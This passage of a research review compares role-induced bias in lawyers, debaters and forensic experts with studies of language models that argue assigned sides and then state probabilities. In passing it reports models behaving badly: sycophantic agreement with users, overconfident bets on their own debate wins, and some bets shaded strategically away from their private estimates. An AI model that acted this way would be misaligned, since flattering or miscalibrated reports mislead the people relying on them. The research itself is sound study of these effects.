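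Engel and Glöckner found little sign that the bias came from looking mostly at evidence for one's own side. They could check this because students had to click on an item to reread it while writing. Prosecution and defence interns reopened the incriminating pages equally often, 2.13 and 2.12 times per page, and the exonerating ones almost equally often. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, put the path through rereading at 0.02, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The path through the changed weights was 0.31, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.44. Once the analysis held those weights constant, the effect of the role disappeared.

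This rules out biased rereading better than it rules out biased search. Every student had already read the whole file, whereas a practising lawyer decides which witnesses to look for. The evidence that coherence shifts are the cause also has a gap, because the students rated the evidence for the second time after they had predicted the verdict. Some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their prediction.

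Students who took longer over the prediction showed less bias. When Engel and Glöckner split the first group at the median time, the quicker half had a clear role gap (p = 0.003) and the slower half had no detectable gap (p = 0.66). The second experiment gave a similar split, but the direct test of whether the gap shrinks with time was not significant (p = 0.24). The researchers measured the time but did not assign it, so reflection may weaken the bias, or people without a bias may find the case harder and need longer.

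### Law students and competitive debaters

The students in Bonn were laypeople dealing with a question of fact. Law schools train their students to see that both sides of a legal question can have good arguments, which might protect them from this bias. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested 391 students at two leading American law schools. In groups of three, they staged a Supreme Court hearing of an insider-trading case, with one student arguing for the government, one arguing for the defendant, and one sitting as a justice. In most semesters they received their roles in class, read for 15 to 30 minutes and argued for ten. Half of the government's advocates then predicted that the government would win, compared with 40 per cent of the justices and a fifth of the defendant's advocates.

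A gap of 30 points in predicted winners can reflect a smaller gap in probability, since a student who moves from 0.48 to 0.52 changes the predicted winner. Spamann's students were on average about 72 per cent sure of their choice. If that figure was the same for all roles and both predicted winners, the government's advocates gave the government a chance of about 0.50 on average, and the defendant's advocates gave it about 0.37. This gap of 0.13 is close to those in Bonn.

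The bias seems to persist even after long preparation. Eigen and Listokin (2012) surveyed law students at the end of moot court competitions, when the median student had worked on the case for more than 30 hours, and students still tended to think the merits favoured their own side. In the one semester when Spamann assigned roles five days ahead, the gap was 29 points, although only 51 advocates took part.

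The best test outside the classroom comes from competitive debating, where organisers assign sides at random and give teams 15 minutes to prepare. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters at four international tournaments, on 19 motions such as whether to regret the EU's freedom of movement. Before each debate, they asked debaters how likely it was that a factual statement was true, where its truth would help one side. They also asked how likely the teams in favour of the motion were to win most of the parallel debates in other rooms, so that debaters' confidence in their own skill wouldn't affect the answer. Debaters assigned to support the motion gave probabilities 7.2 points higher on the facts and 5.9 points higher on the parallel debates. On the facts, the assigned side affected debaters' beliefs more than their own politics did.

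These gaps are much smaller than those among students in mock trials. The effects, in standard deviations, averaged about a fifth of those in earlier laboratory studies, counting a third, weaker measure based on donations to charity. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that journals prefer large effects and that laboratory researchers pick cases that leave plenty of room for bias.

Hearing the other side for an hour did not significantly change either gap between the debaters, which afterwards stood at 5.1 points on the facts and 7.9 on the parallel debates. The debaters had been listening, since they could now name more arguments for their opponents' side (3.5 on average, up from 2.8). At the two online tournaments, the researchers asked about the facts again on the second day, and most of the gap remained. Debaters with above-average experience had less than half the usual gap on the facts,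 but they were just as biased about the parallel debates.

The researchers paid for accuracy with a lottery in which the chance of winning was one minus the squared error of the stated probability, so the average chance of winning is one minus the Brier score. Online debaters had an average chance of 0.656 (a Brier score of 0.344) when the prize was €5 and 0.653 (0.347) when it was €50. Adjudicators, who answered the same questions without being assigned a side, had an average chance of 0.693 (0.307). All three Brier scores are worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent every time, so the questions were hard and the answers overconfident.

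The debaters' extra 0.04 is about 25 times the minimum that their role gap implies. The role may not explain all of it, because adjudicators tend to be accomplished debaters and may know more. The adjudicators also knew about the bias. When asked to predict its size, they overestimated it somewhat on the facts and were almost exactly right on the parallel debates.

*Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)* (Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data with other statistical models and confirmed the main results. It also compared debaters' answers with the survey at the start of each tournament. Debaters who supported a motion had moved 9.3 points toward it, while opponents had not moved away from it and were, if anything, 1.5 points closer. The bias could affect only supporters, or all debaters could have drifted about 5 points toward the motion while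 also being pulled about 4 points toward their assigned side. The adjudicators' average answer lay between those of the two sides, which fits the second explanation better.

### Lawyers' forecasts of their own cases

Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, studied how well practising lawyers predict real outcomes, which none of these experiments shows. They asked 481 American lawyers with a case set for trial to name the minimum result they hoped to achieve and the probability of achieving it, then compared the forecasts with the results once the cases had ended. The lawyers were overconfident overall, and those with more years of practice were no better calibrated. The most confident group put their chances at 86 to 100 per cent but reached their goal only 70 per cent of the time (UCI News, *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study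 finds*).

The most confident lawyers thus overestimated their chances by at least 16 percentage points. This adds at least 0.16² = 0.0256 to their Brier score, four times the minimum for the role in the first Bonn experiment. According to the same release, lawyers who were more than 65 per cent confident reached their goals less often than those who were less confident. If so, their confidence was a poor predictor of which cases would go well, perhaps because confident lawyers also set harder goals.

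It is unclear how much of this comes from the role. Lawyers have some choice of clients, so a lawyer may have believed in the case before taking it, as Eigen and Listokin pointed out. People are also often overconfident about things they have no stake in. Because the lawyers estimated only their own success, a bias toward their own side would produce the same pattern as a general tendency to give high probabilities. Asking both lawyers in each case for the chance that their side would win could separate the two. Honest answers should add up to one on average, and so would answers that are merely too extreme in both directions, but a bias toward one's own side would push the sum above one.

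### Experts who think they know their employer

Expert witnesses are supposed to be neutral even when one party pays them, so strictly speaking they have no assigned advocacy role. They still tend to favour that party, a bias called *adversarial allegiance*. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts scored each offender on two standard risk-assessment instruments, and those who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher scores.

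The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, this means a randomly chosen "prosecution" expert would rate the offender as riskier than a randomly chosen "defence" expert about 73 per cent of the time. With no bias, the figure would be 50 per cent. The effect was clearer on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which relies more on the clinician's judgment, than on an actuarial tool for predicting sexual and violent reoffending.

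A rival explanation for partisan experts in real trials is that the parties hire people who already lean their way, or that experts choose the side they agree with. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 American forensic psychologists about cases that could end in a death sentence. Nine per cent would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution. This group opposed the death penalty most strongly. No psychologist would work for the prosecution but refuse the defence, and 68 per cent would accept a case from anyone.

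Murrie and colleagues chose which side each expert appeared to be working for, so self-selection cannot explain their result. Neal regards selection and the adversarial process as complementary explanations, with the process adding to any leaning an expert already has. Her survey tested only part of the selection explanation, because it covered which cases experts would accept but not which experts lawyers would hire. It also doesn't show that experts who oppose the death penalty would score the same offender differently.

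### Attempts to correct the bias

Telling people to be neutral has shown little effect. In two semesters Spamann reminded half of his students that they had been advocates and that he now wanted the opinion of "a neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 points with the reminder and 31 among students who received their roles in class and saw no reminder. The margin of error on the 26-point gap is also 26 points, so the comparison could have missed a useful improvement. Stark and Milyavsky (2019) reviewed older studies in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* and reported that neither warnings about a bias nor appeals to be fair and objective did much to reduce it.

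Asking people to consider the weaknesses of their own case works better, at least in simulations. In 1997, Babcock and colleagues eliminated the bias by having participants write down these weaknesses before they negotiated. Stark and Milyavsky tried this with 468 students from twelve American law schools, who represented the plaintiff or the defendant in a simulated injury case. It reduced the bias in the students' predictions of the judge's award, even among those with a strong dislike of ambiguity, who were otherwise the most biased. But the students' views of what would be a fair settlement stayed biased.

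Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked some practising lawyers why they might not reach their goal, but this did not improve the lawyers' calibration. The researchers suggest that lawyers are harder to correct because they are more invested in real cases. The studies also measured success differently. In the simulations, success meant a smaller gap between the two sides, which does not guarantee good calibration. The study of lawyers compared their predictions with the actual outcomes of their cases.

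More elaborate procedures have had mixed results. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) tested one from intelligence work. The analyst draws up a table with the evidence in the rows and the possible explanations in the columns, marks each item as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation, and deletes the items that do not distinguish between them. The analyst then chooses the explanation with the fewest inconsistencies. In the study, 159 people trained in credibility assessment judged an allegation of child sexual abuse on behalf of the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. About half used the table, and the others followed the usual German procedure, which also requires experts to consider alternative explanations.

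With the usual procedure, people working for the victim's lawyer put the probability that the allegation was true at 28 per cent on average, and those working for the defence put it at 22 per cent. With the table, the averages were 27 and 19 per cent. Neither the employer nor the method had a statistically significant effect on these ratings, though the employer's effect came close (p = 0.060). The employer did affect which evidence people called most important, and the table did not change that. With this sample, the researchers could expect to detect medium-sized effects but might have missed small ones. Each participant had also read a letter setting out the employer's view of the case, so the difference in which evidence they called most important may be due to what the letter said rather than who sent it.

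If coherence shifts cause the bias, such a table might fail because people fill it in with evidence they have already reinterpreted. Counting inconsistencies also treats a weak objection and a decisive one alike, and participants could still weigh the result against their own impression.

According to Spamann, Schweizer (2018) had more success, eliminating the bias by asking people for the separate probabilities that go into a Bayesian calculation and then showing them the result. His participants were not lawyers, and the question was not a legal one.

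Babcock and colleagues showed in 1995 that the bias appears only if people know their role while reading the file. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in 2019 and found an effect on predictions less than half as large, 0.39 standard deviations against 0.93. Spamann suggests that people who read the file before learning their side may form a more neutral view and keep it while arguing, but nobody has yet tested this with advocates. Practising lawyers could seldom work in that order, because they usually first hear of a case from the client who wants to hire them.

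## Language models that argue a side and then state a probability

Asking both sides how likely they are to win can reveal a bias toward their own side, in language models as well as in lawyers. Prasad and Nguyen (2025) asked debating models this question in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*. By the end of debates between different models, the two sides' stated probabilities added up to 1.67 on average, rather than 1.

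### Private bets on winning

Prasad and Nguyen had ten models debate six policy motions, such as whether to cap any individual's voting rights in a large social media platform at 15 per cent. In each debate, they assigned one model to propose the motion and another to oppose it. Each model gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. In each round, the two models wrote their speeches simultaneously, without seeing each other's. After each speech, a debater placed a private bet from 0 to 100 on its own victory and explained the bet in a private note.

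The researchers ran 60 debates in each of four conditions. In one, different models debated each other. In the other three, each model debated a copy of itself and was told that the copy was equally competent. The table's last column gives the minimum that the closing bets add to the debaters' mean Brier score.

| Condition | Opening bet | Rebuttal bet | Closing bet | Both closing bets above 75 | Minimum added to Brier score |
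|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 61.7% of debates | 0.111 |
| Copies | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% | 0.064 |
| Copies, told their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 0% | 0.005 |
| Copies, bets visible to both | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 33.3% | 0.058 |

If the proposer bets that it has a probability a of winning and the opposer bets b on itself, the opposer gives the proposer a chance of 1 − b. The role gap is therefore g = a − (1 − b) = a + b − 1, and the minimum is (g/2)². With both average bets at 0.833, the gap is 0.665 and the minimum is about 0.11. If both debaters bet 0.833, the winner has a squared error of 0.03 and the loser 0.69, for a mean of 0.36. Two debaters who always bet 0.5 would score 0.25. The minimum is about seventeen times the one for the first group of mock-trial interns that Engel and Glöckner tested, although those students were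 predicting a judge's decision and not their own success.

Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible for both sides to have more than a 75 per cent chance of winning. That is true of the actual chances, but both debaters can reasonably be optimistic in a particular debate, since each has just written a speech that the other has not seen. Over many debates, though, the bets should average 50, because every debate has exactly one winner. This holds even if one side of the motion is easier to defend, because its debaters should then bet more and their opponents correspondingly less.

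When different models debated each other, nine of the ten became significantly more confident from the opening to the closing speech. Gemma 3 27B's confidence rose from 67.5 to 88.3, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 65.4 to 64.0. Overconfidence did not depend noticeably on a model's size or on whether it was a reasoning model.

Telling the copies that they had exactly a 50 per cent chance brought the average opening bet down to 50.0, but the models differed widely. The average then rose by seven points, and about half of that rise came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which went from 36 to 54, and Qwen-Max, which went from 43 to 62. Gemini's rise brought its average bet closer to 50. Two other models, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, finished where they started, at about 50.

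It is also uncertain how reliably such a statement works. Prasad and Nguyen say the condition with visible bets only implied even chances, but the prompt they print for it states the 50 per cent chance outright. If they used that prompt, the models' opening estimate was 63.5 per cent even though they had been told the chance was 50.

### Expecting to win and believing the claim

The debaters bet on whether they will win, not on whether the motion is true. A debater can predict a win for a claim it rates as false, just as a lawyer can expect an acquittal for a client who is probably guilty. The motions are also policy recommendations, so there are no known answers against which to check anyone's beliefs.

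Prasad and Nguyen had six AI judges decide the debates between different models, but the judges were unanimous in only 38 per cent of the debates and favoured the opposing side in 72 per cent. Because this made the winners hard to establish, they based their conclusions on the fact that only one side can win.

A debater's bet on winning depends on how strong it thinks its side is and how skilled it considers itself. Schwardmann and colleagues excluded the effect of skill by asking human debaters how the same motion would fare in other rooms. Having a model debate a copy of itself serves a similar purpose, and opening bets were nine points lower against copies than against other models. But models responded weakly to what they were told about their opponent. In another test, Prasad and Nguyen told models facing copies that their opponent was a highly skilled debater. The average opening bet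 was 63.9, almost the same as when the models knew that the opponent was their equal.

The bets may also reflect the payoff rules, which the researchers describe in their instructions to another model that checked the bets against the private notes. A winner receives its own bet plus its opponent's, and a loser forfeits its bet. If a debater's own bet pays even money, this rule rewards exaggeration, unlike the Brier score. A debater with a 60 per cent chance of winning should bet all 100, because each extra unit is more likely to be won than lost.

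The notes suggest that most debaters did not exploit it. Only 40 to 50 per cent of the notes contained a number, but in debates between different models, the bet differed from that number in 9.4 per cent of the cases where there was one. When bets were visible, the figure was 20.4 per cent, and some debaters wrote that they were betting strategically.

A tendency to answer with high numbers could also push the total above one. Prasad and Nguyen point out that training on human ratings makes models more likely to give scores such as 7 out of 10. Researchers could test for this by asking half the debaters for the *opponent's* chance of winning, which the same tendency would inflate. But a fixed tendency would not explain why the bets rose during the debate.

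Human debaters are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study by Meer and Van Wesep in which American college debaters put their chances of winning at 65 per cent on average, close to the opening bets of models that debated copies of themselves. The students' estimates varied far more, with a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with 8 for opening bets in debates between different models. This may mean that people paid more attention to the particular debate.

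The experiments ran from February to May 2025, so all of these models date from early 2025 or before. Much stronger models have since replaced them, and the figures may not hold for current ones.

### Whether the assigned side causes the rise

Every debater had an assigned side, so the experiment has no baseline for measuring how much the assignment contributed to the rise. The debate instructions may account for some of it. In the opening speech, a debater only had to prove its side. In the rebuttal and the closing speech, it had to explain under set headings why it was winning, and it then placed its bet with that explanation as the most recent text in its context.

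Prasad and Nguyen reduced the rise in bets by asking debaters facing copies of themselves to consider why the opponent might win as well as why they might. The bets rose 3 points, from 67.0 to 70.1, compared with 11 points without this request. A similar remedy worked in simulated lawsuits, where participants wrote down the weaknesses of their own case. Most of the overconfidence remained, though, since closing bets of 70.1 still add at least 0.040 to the Brier score.

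One-sided reading is a less likely explanation. A debater had seen only its own speech at the opening bet, but had seen three of its own speeches and two of its opponent's by the closing bet. If confidence followed the share of text that favoured the debater's side, it should have fallen.

Confidence also rises when no model is assigned a side. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), groups of typically three, five or seven open-weight models worked on tasks in medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other fields. In most tasks, each model first answered alone and gave a confidence score. It then read the others' answers, scores and explanations and could revise its own answer, for up to five rounds. Average confidence rose by 5.5 points in groups that ended with the right answer and by 10.5 points in groups that ended with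 the wrong one.

Average final confidence was 93.1 for right answers and 89.3 for wrong ones. Subtracting the increases gives starting averages of about 87.6 and 78.9, so the gap between right and wrong answers shrank from 8.7 points to 3.8. Part of this is a ceiling effect, because confidence in right answers started higher and had less room to rise. The increases are closer in log odds, at about 0.65 for right answers and 0.81 for wrong ones, but the gap still narrowed. Discussion therefore raised confidence and made it less informative. Nearly half of the tasks (3,543 of 7,300) ended in a wrong answer, so an average confidence of around 90 was far too high.

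A rise in confidence therefore does not prove that an assigned role caused it, although debates and group discussions may raise confidence for different reasons. In a group, agreement from other models can be real evidence, though it is weaker than it appears when the models share training data and make the same mistakes. In a debate, the opponent disagrees because it was told to, so only the quality of its arguments is informative. Sticking to an earlier answer cannot fully explain the rise in groups either, because models that switched answers also became more confident, by 10.6 points when the final answer was right and 7.4 points when it was wrong.

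To isolate the effect of the assignment, researchers would have to compare debaters with models that read the same speeches and bet on the outcome but have no assigned side. This would be easy to arrange, because the comparison models could be copies of the debaters.

### Commitment to one's own answer

When a model gives a verdict on a claim it has argued for, its own argument is still in its context. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's earlier answer affects it. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, on two-choice questions about the latitude of cities. They took its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two answer letters, rescaled to match its accuracy as closely as possible.

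The researchers then asked the model again. The second prompt either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also included advice from a fictional second model, along with that adviser's stated accuracy. The adviser's answer agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blanked out.

The model changed its answer in 13.1 per cent of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5 per cent when it was hidden. The prompts with the blanked-out advice give the cleanest comparison because they contained no new information about the city, so the model's confidence should have stayed the same on average. It did when the first answer was hidden, but when the answer was visible, the model was 21 points too confident in it. If the model's original confidence was correct, this overconfidence adds at least 0.21² = 0.044 to its Brier score.

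The effect depended on whose answer it was. When Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the first answer came from another model of similar size, showing the answer made no significant difference to how often the model changed it (33.2 per cent of cases when it was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden). A general preference for visible answers should have appeared here too. The researchers conclude that the effect came from the model keeping its answers consistent with its own earlier ones. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept answers more often when they could see them.

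It is less clear that an *assigned* argument would influence the model as strongly as an answer it chose freely. Both occupy the same place in the conversation, but the chosen answer is some evidence about the city because it reflected the model's information. A side assigned by coin toss provides no such evidence, and the model can still read the assignment in the conversation.

One control experiment comes closer to assigning the model an answer. The researchers asked the model which of two numbers was even, then replaced its answer with the wrong one and presented that as the model's own. The model corrected the answer in 74.5 per cent of cases, averaged over the kinds of advice, so it kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time on a task it could do almost perfectly. Words a model never chose can apparently influence it when they appear as its own. However, the researchers did not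 test this task with the wrong answer attributed to somebody else, so the model may have kept it for another reason.

### Giving way to the other side

A debater also reads its opponent's speeches, and opposition can sway models too easily. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, disagreement from the adviser moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule warrants, compared with 1.1 times for agreement. After opposing advice, Gemma gave up its first answer in 85 per cent of cases when that answer was hidden and in 39 per cent when it was visible.

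After opposing advice, the model was 30 points less confident in its answer than an ideal observer when the answer was hidden, and 9 points more confident when it was visible. In the visible case, two large errors partly cancelled out. A debater's final confidence could also look reasonable only because its errors happen to cancel, and a longer speech from either side might make them cancel less.

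A model can even become less attached to an opinion when it plays the person who holds it. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and publicly acknowledge replies that change their mind. The researchers paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. Eight models judged each reply twice, once while playing the post's author and once as an outside observer predicting the author's reaction.

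All eight models accepted more replies when they played the author than when they played an observer, which is the reverse of what role-induced bias would predict. The largest change that Chen and colleagues describe was in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Its error rates imply that it accepted about 80 per cent of the replies as the author and 20 per cent as an observer, when it should have accepted 50 per cent. Chen and colleagues suspect that a model playing the author treats the reply as coming from a user and tends to agree with it.

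Unlike advocates, the models had not written the post or defended the opinion in their own words, so they had no earlier statements of their own to stay consistent with, which may explain the result. They also gave a yes-or-no answer about a change of mind, not a probability that the opinion was correct. Under either description of the role, their judgments agreed only slightly with those of the people who wrote the posts, so neither description gives a reliable measure of how persuasive a reply was.

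In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, pairs of models from different families debated moral dilemmas and whether to comply with potentially unsafe requests. Each model took a side and tried to convince the other over ten rounds. Afterwards, GPT-5 changed its original answer in 54.7 per cent of cases, DeepSeek V3.1 in 44.4 per cent, and Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B in about a quarter.

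The meaning of these changes depends on which side a model argued. If GPT-5 defended its original answer, it switched to its opponent's position more than half the time, which is strong evidence against a one-way pull toward the defended side. If it defended the opposite answer, the assigned role could have biased it. Separating the results by assigned side would distinguish these cases. The study would also need to report how often models change their answers when asked the same question twice without a debate, especially because the researchers picked safety questions on which models disagreed.

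Reading political books and other publications, without any debate, led Grok 4 to change its position on 27.2 per cent of political survey questions and GPT-5 on 13.5 per cent. When the models instead researched the topics on the web, the figures were 10.8 and 1.7 per cent. The research agents had less text in context because they mostly kept short excerpts and summaries.

The researchers then tested whether relevant information caused these changes in position by masking up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic. With conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed its position in 90 per cent of cases, the same rate as before. For other combinations of model and text, the rate rose or fell without a clear pattern. Much of the change may therefore come from a text's general outlook, which a model should give little weight when the evidence on the question is gone. An argument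 written for an assigned side has such an outlook throughout.

### Arguing at full strength without changing sides

Language models do not seem to need to convince themselves of a position to argue it well, though people may. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on 220 questions without a correct answer, such as whether a universal basic income should replace means-tested welfare. They forced each model to choose a side six times per question and took the more frequent choice as its own position. In separate conversations, they asked each model for the strongest good-faith argument for each side.

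Two other models scored every argument from −4 to +4 according to which side it supported and how strongly. For each question, half the difference between the scores for the two assigned sides measures how closely the arguing model followed its instructions. This averaged 3.87 out of a possible 4. The mean of those two scores, with positive values favoring the arguing model's own side, measures how much its own position showed in its arguments. This was close to zero.

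The models retained their own positions when they argued an assigned side. Pradhan and colleagues trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations, to detect whether a request matched the model's own position. The probe worked well above chance in all three open-weight models, including when the request was to argue an assigned side. The researchers also pushed the activations in the direction that signalled agreement or disagreement. This reversed the advice that two of the models gave to users, but all three still argued their assigned side almost as strongly as before.

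This is the best evidence that advocacy can leave a model's own judgment intact. In Engel and Glöckner's account of people, by contrast, working on one side of a case changes how strong the evidence seems. But Pradhan and colleagues did not ask for a verdict after the argument. The internal signal is present before the model writes its first word, so detecting it does not show how writing the whole argument would affect the model's judgment. The probe may also pick up something broader than the model's opinion, such as how far the model is from its usual manner as an assistant.

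The arguments could distort a probability the model gives later in the same conversation. In 99 per cent of them, the model stated the assigned view as its own, so a later request for an honest probability would follow a confident statement of belief in the model's own words. Kumaran and colleagues found that a visible answer raised the model's confidence only when the model treated it as its own. An argument written in the first person seems more likely to have this effect than one that opens by naming the assignment. Researchers could easily test this.

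Models are less faithful to a role when it conflicts with evidence. The charitable advocate that Dietrich studied gave up its role on distorted statements, but it had a fact-check and was required to give an assessment. Pradhan and colleagues openly asked for a one-sided case on questions that no fact-check could settle, so the two findings are compatible. Experiments on calibration need questions with known answers, but these are the questions on which a model is most likely to abandon a false side. A small role gap might then mean only that the model never really argued its assigned side. Scoring the arguments for strength, as Pradhan and colleagues did, would reveal this.

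### What a fresh conversation removes

Arguing a side in a conversation does not change a language model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. It can affect the model's verdict only through the text of that conversation, which includes the instruction, the argument and any reasoning the model wrote. If a developer asks only the question in a new conversation, the assigned side has no effect on the verdict, though the verdict may still be badly calibrated for other reasons.

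A language model can be asked to judge a question a second time without any memory of the first, which is impossible with a person. Kumaran and colleagues relied on this difference when they hid the model's first answer from it. The mock-trial interns whom Engel and Glöckner tested knew that their role had ended, but they still remembered the pleading they had just written.

Starting a new conversation does not always remove the influence of an earlier debate. Some assistants keep a memory across conversations, and a system may pass a summary of the debate to the model that gives the verdict. In training, rewarding a model for winning debates changes its weights, so any resulting overconfidence would carry over into every new conversation.

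Starting afresh also discards any useful facts that the model recalled while arguing. A compromise is to give the new copy the finished argument and attribute it to another model. For one-word answers, this attribution removed the extra commitment that Kumaran and colleagues observed. It may not work for a 600-word argument, because the text would still present evidence selected for one side and could sway any reader. Adding the argument for the other side would reduce that problem.

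None of these studies asked a model to argue an assigned side, released it from that role, and then asked it for the probability of a claim whose truth the researchers knew. *To Manipulate or Not* came closest, but its debaters gave ratings instead of probabilities and may still have been answering in character. There is therefore no direct estimate of how much assigned advocacy worsens a model's Brier score on questions of fact.

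## Personas and sycophancy compared with assigned advocacy

Nobody has directly measured what arguing an assigned side does to a model's probabilities on questions of fact, but researchers know more about two other effects, personas and sycophancy. A *persona* is an identity that a prompt gives a model, such as a profession or a political outlook. *Sycophancy* is a model's shift toward the view of the user it is talking to, beyond what the evidence supports. Either can move an answer for reasons unrelated to the truth, and so might an assigned side. However, the three place different demands on the model, so a finding about one may not hold for another.

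### Which answers comply with the prompt

An advocacy role fixes the conclusion. A model told to "argue that Smith is guilty" can comply only by arguing for guilt. A persona such as "You are a retired teacher" fixes an identity but leaves the conclusion open, since retired teachers can disagree about whether Smith is guilty. Sycophancy doesn't require an instruction to favor either side. If a user says "Smith looks guilty to me, what do you think?", the model is free to give any answer, but a sycophantic model drifts toward guilt to please the user.

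The prompt "You are a defence lawyer; is he guilty?" is harder to classify. It assigns a persona, because defence lawyers sometimes believe that their clients are guilty, so both "yes" and "no" comply. But the model has to guess whether the question is for the lawyer in court, the lawyer in private or the model itself, so a probability of 0.2 could be role-play or an honest estimate. Adding "argue for acquittal" turns the prompt into an advocacy role, at least for the argument. If the user instead says "I'm his defence lawyer; is he guilty?", the model has no assigned role, and leaning toward innocence to suit the lawyer would be sycophancy.

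Prompts often assign both a profession and a side. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had two models summarise 200 rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court from different legal perspectives. The defence attorney's prompt also told the model to set out the arguments for its client and refute likely counterarguments. The prosecutor's prompt required it to consider both incriminating and exculpatory facts, as Swiss law does. A difference between the two summaries could therefore come from the profession or from the order to argue.

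Cho and colleagues had three annotators with Swiss legal training read summaries of five criminal cases. The annotators judged all the summaries that OpenAI's o1 wrote as a defence attorney to be favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than a fifth of those it wrote as a prosecutor. An automated measure showed a much smaller difference between the roles. It took the share of favourable facts that a summary included and subtracted the share of unfavourable ones. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, it averaged 0.012 for defence attorneys, 0.001 for prosecutors and 0.047 for summaries with no role, so the model favoured the defence most when it had no role. The annotators may have responded more to how the summaries were argued than to which facts they contained. The study measured only the slant of the summaries and did not ask for a verdict.

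Whether a persona works like an assigned side depends on both the persona and the question. A political identity can come close to determining the conclusion. A model that has to answer as a lifelong Republican has perhaps one answer on tax cuts that sounds in character, but the persona doesn't constrain its answer about the latitude of a city.

### Personas, accuracy and direction

*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023), the first large study of the side effects of personas, measured only accuracy. It gave four models 19 identities defined by race, gender, religion, disability or politics, and tested them on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. When asked directly, ChatGPT-3.5 denied that disability affects mathematical ability. But when it answered as a physically disabled person, its accuracy was more than a third lower than when it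 answered as "a human". In 58 per cent of that persona's errors, the model declined to answer, often saying that such a person could not. GPT-4-Turbo was the least affected of the four, but its accuracy still fell for 42 per cent of the personas.

These models are long out of date, and the result transfers poorly to advocacy because a religious person has no stake in the answer to a chemistry question. The errors reflect what the model assumed such a person could do, rather than a pull toward one side. Lower accuracy also doesn't show that calibration got worse, because a model that lowers its confidence to match is as well calibrated as before.

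Psychologists call a pull toward a preferred conclusion motivated reasoning, and the evidence for it in language models is mixed. Dash and colleagues reported it in models assigned traits such as a political affiliation or a gender, in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (2025). Pate, He and colleagues tested ten models without personas in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) and found no human-like pattern.

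Pate and colleagues repeated four experiments on American political opinion, with 8,558 human participants in total. In one, telling some participants that they would later have to justify their party affiliation made them agree more with their party's position on an energy law. The models received the same texts and questions and rated their support on the same scales. Their ratings did not rise and fall with the human ones across the experimental conditions in any consistent way. Only three of the ten models answered often enough to be compared with people in all four experiments. In one experiment, they also gave some models demographic personas, but those models did not reproduce the human results either.

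This study, too, measured which way judgments leaned, without right answers or probabilities. It is weak evidence that advocacy roles are harmless, because a reminder of party affiliation can only sway a reasoner who has one. Most of these models had none, whereas an advocacy role assigns the model a side. A model that doesn't reproduce human bias can also have a different bias.

Another study of direction, *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), collected 432,000 decisions from 20 models playing jurors in invented American criminal cases. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases and gave each juror a persona with a biography and a political score from −5 (conservative) to +5 (liberal). Each juror acquitted the defendant or picked a charge that a legal expert had rated for severity from 0 to 15. Conservative jurors chose the harshest verdicts and liberal jurors the most lenient, with neutral jurors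 in between. For most models, jurors also responded better to a statement from a defendant whose background suited their politics.

Nobody assigned these jurors a side, but their verdicts still moved in a predictable direction. However, Wu designed the cases to be arguable, so there was no correct verdict, and the jurors gave no probabilities. A model whose biography includes the word "conservative" may also be imitating conservative jurors based on what it has learned about them.

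The defendants' statements show that one-sided speech can backfire. They made the average verdict harsher in 15 of the 20 models, though between 68 and 86 per cent of verdicts, depending on the model, did not change. Some jurors took an expression of remorse as an admission.

Personas may also change more than the words a model produces. In *Persona Perspectives* (2026), three probes used a model's internal activations to estimate how likely it was to treat a statement as true. The estimates for the same statements were 3 to 21 per cent under a liberal persona and 67 to 97 per cent under a conservative one. Pradhan and colleagues, by contrast, could still detect a model's own position from its activations while it argued an assigned side. These results do not establish that personas affect a model's internal activations more than advocacy roles do, because the probes measured different things.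 Running the truth probes on a model that is arguing an assigned side would allow a direct comparison.

### Confidence under a persona

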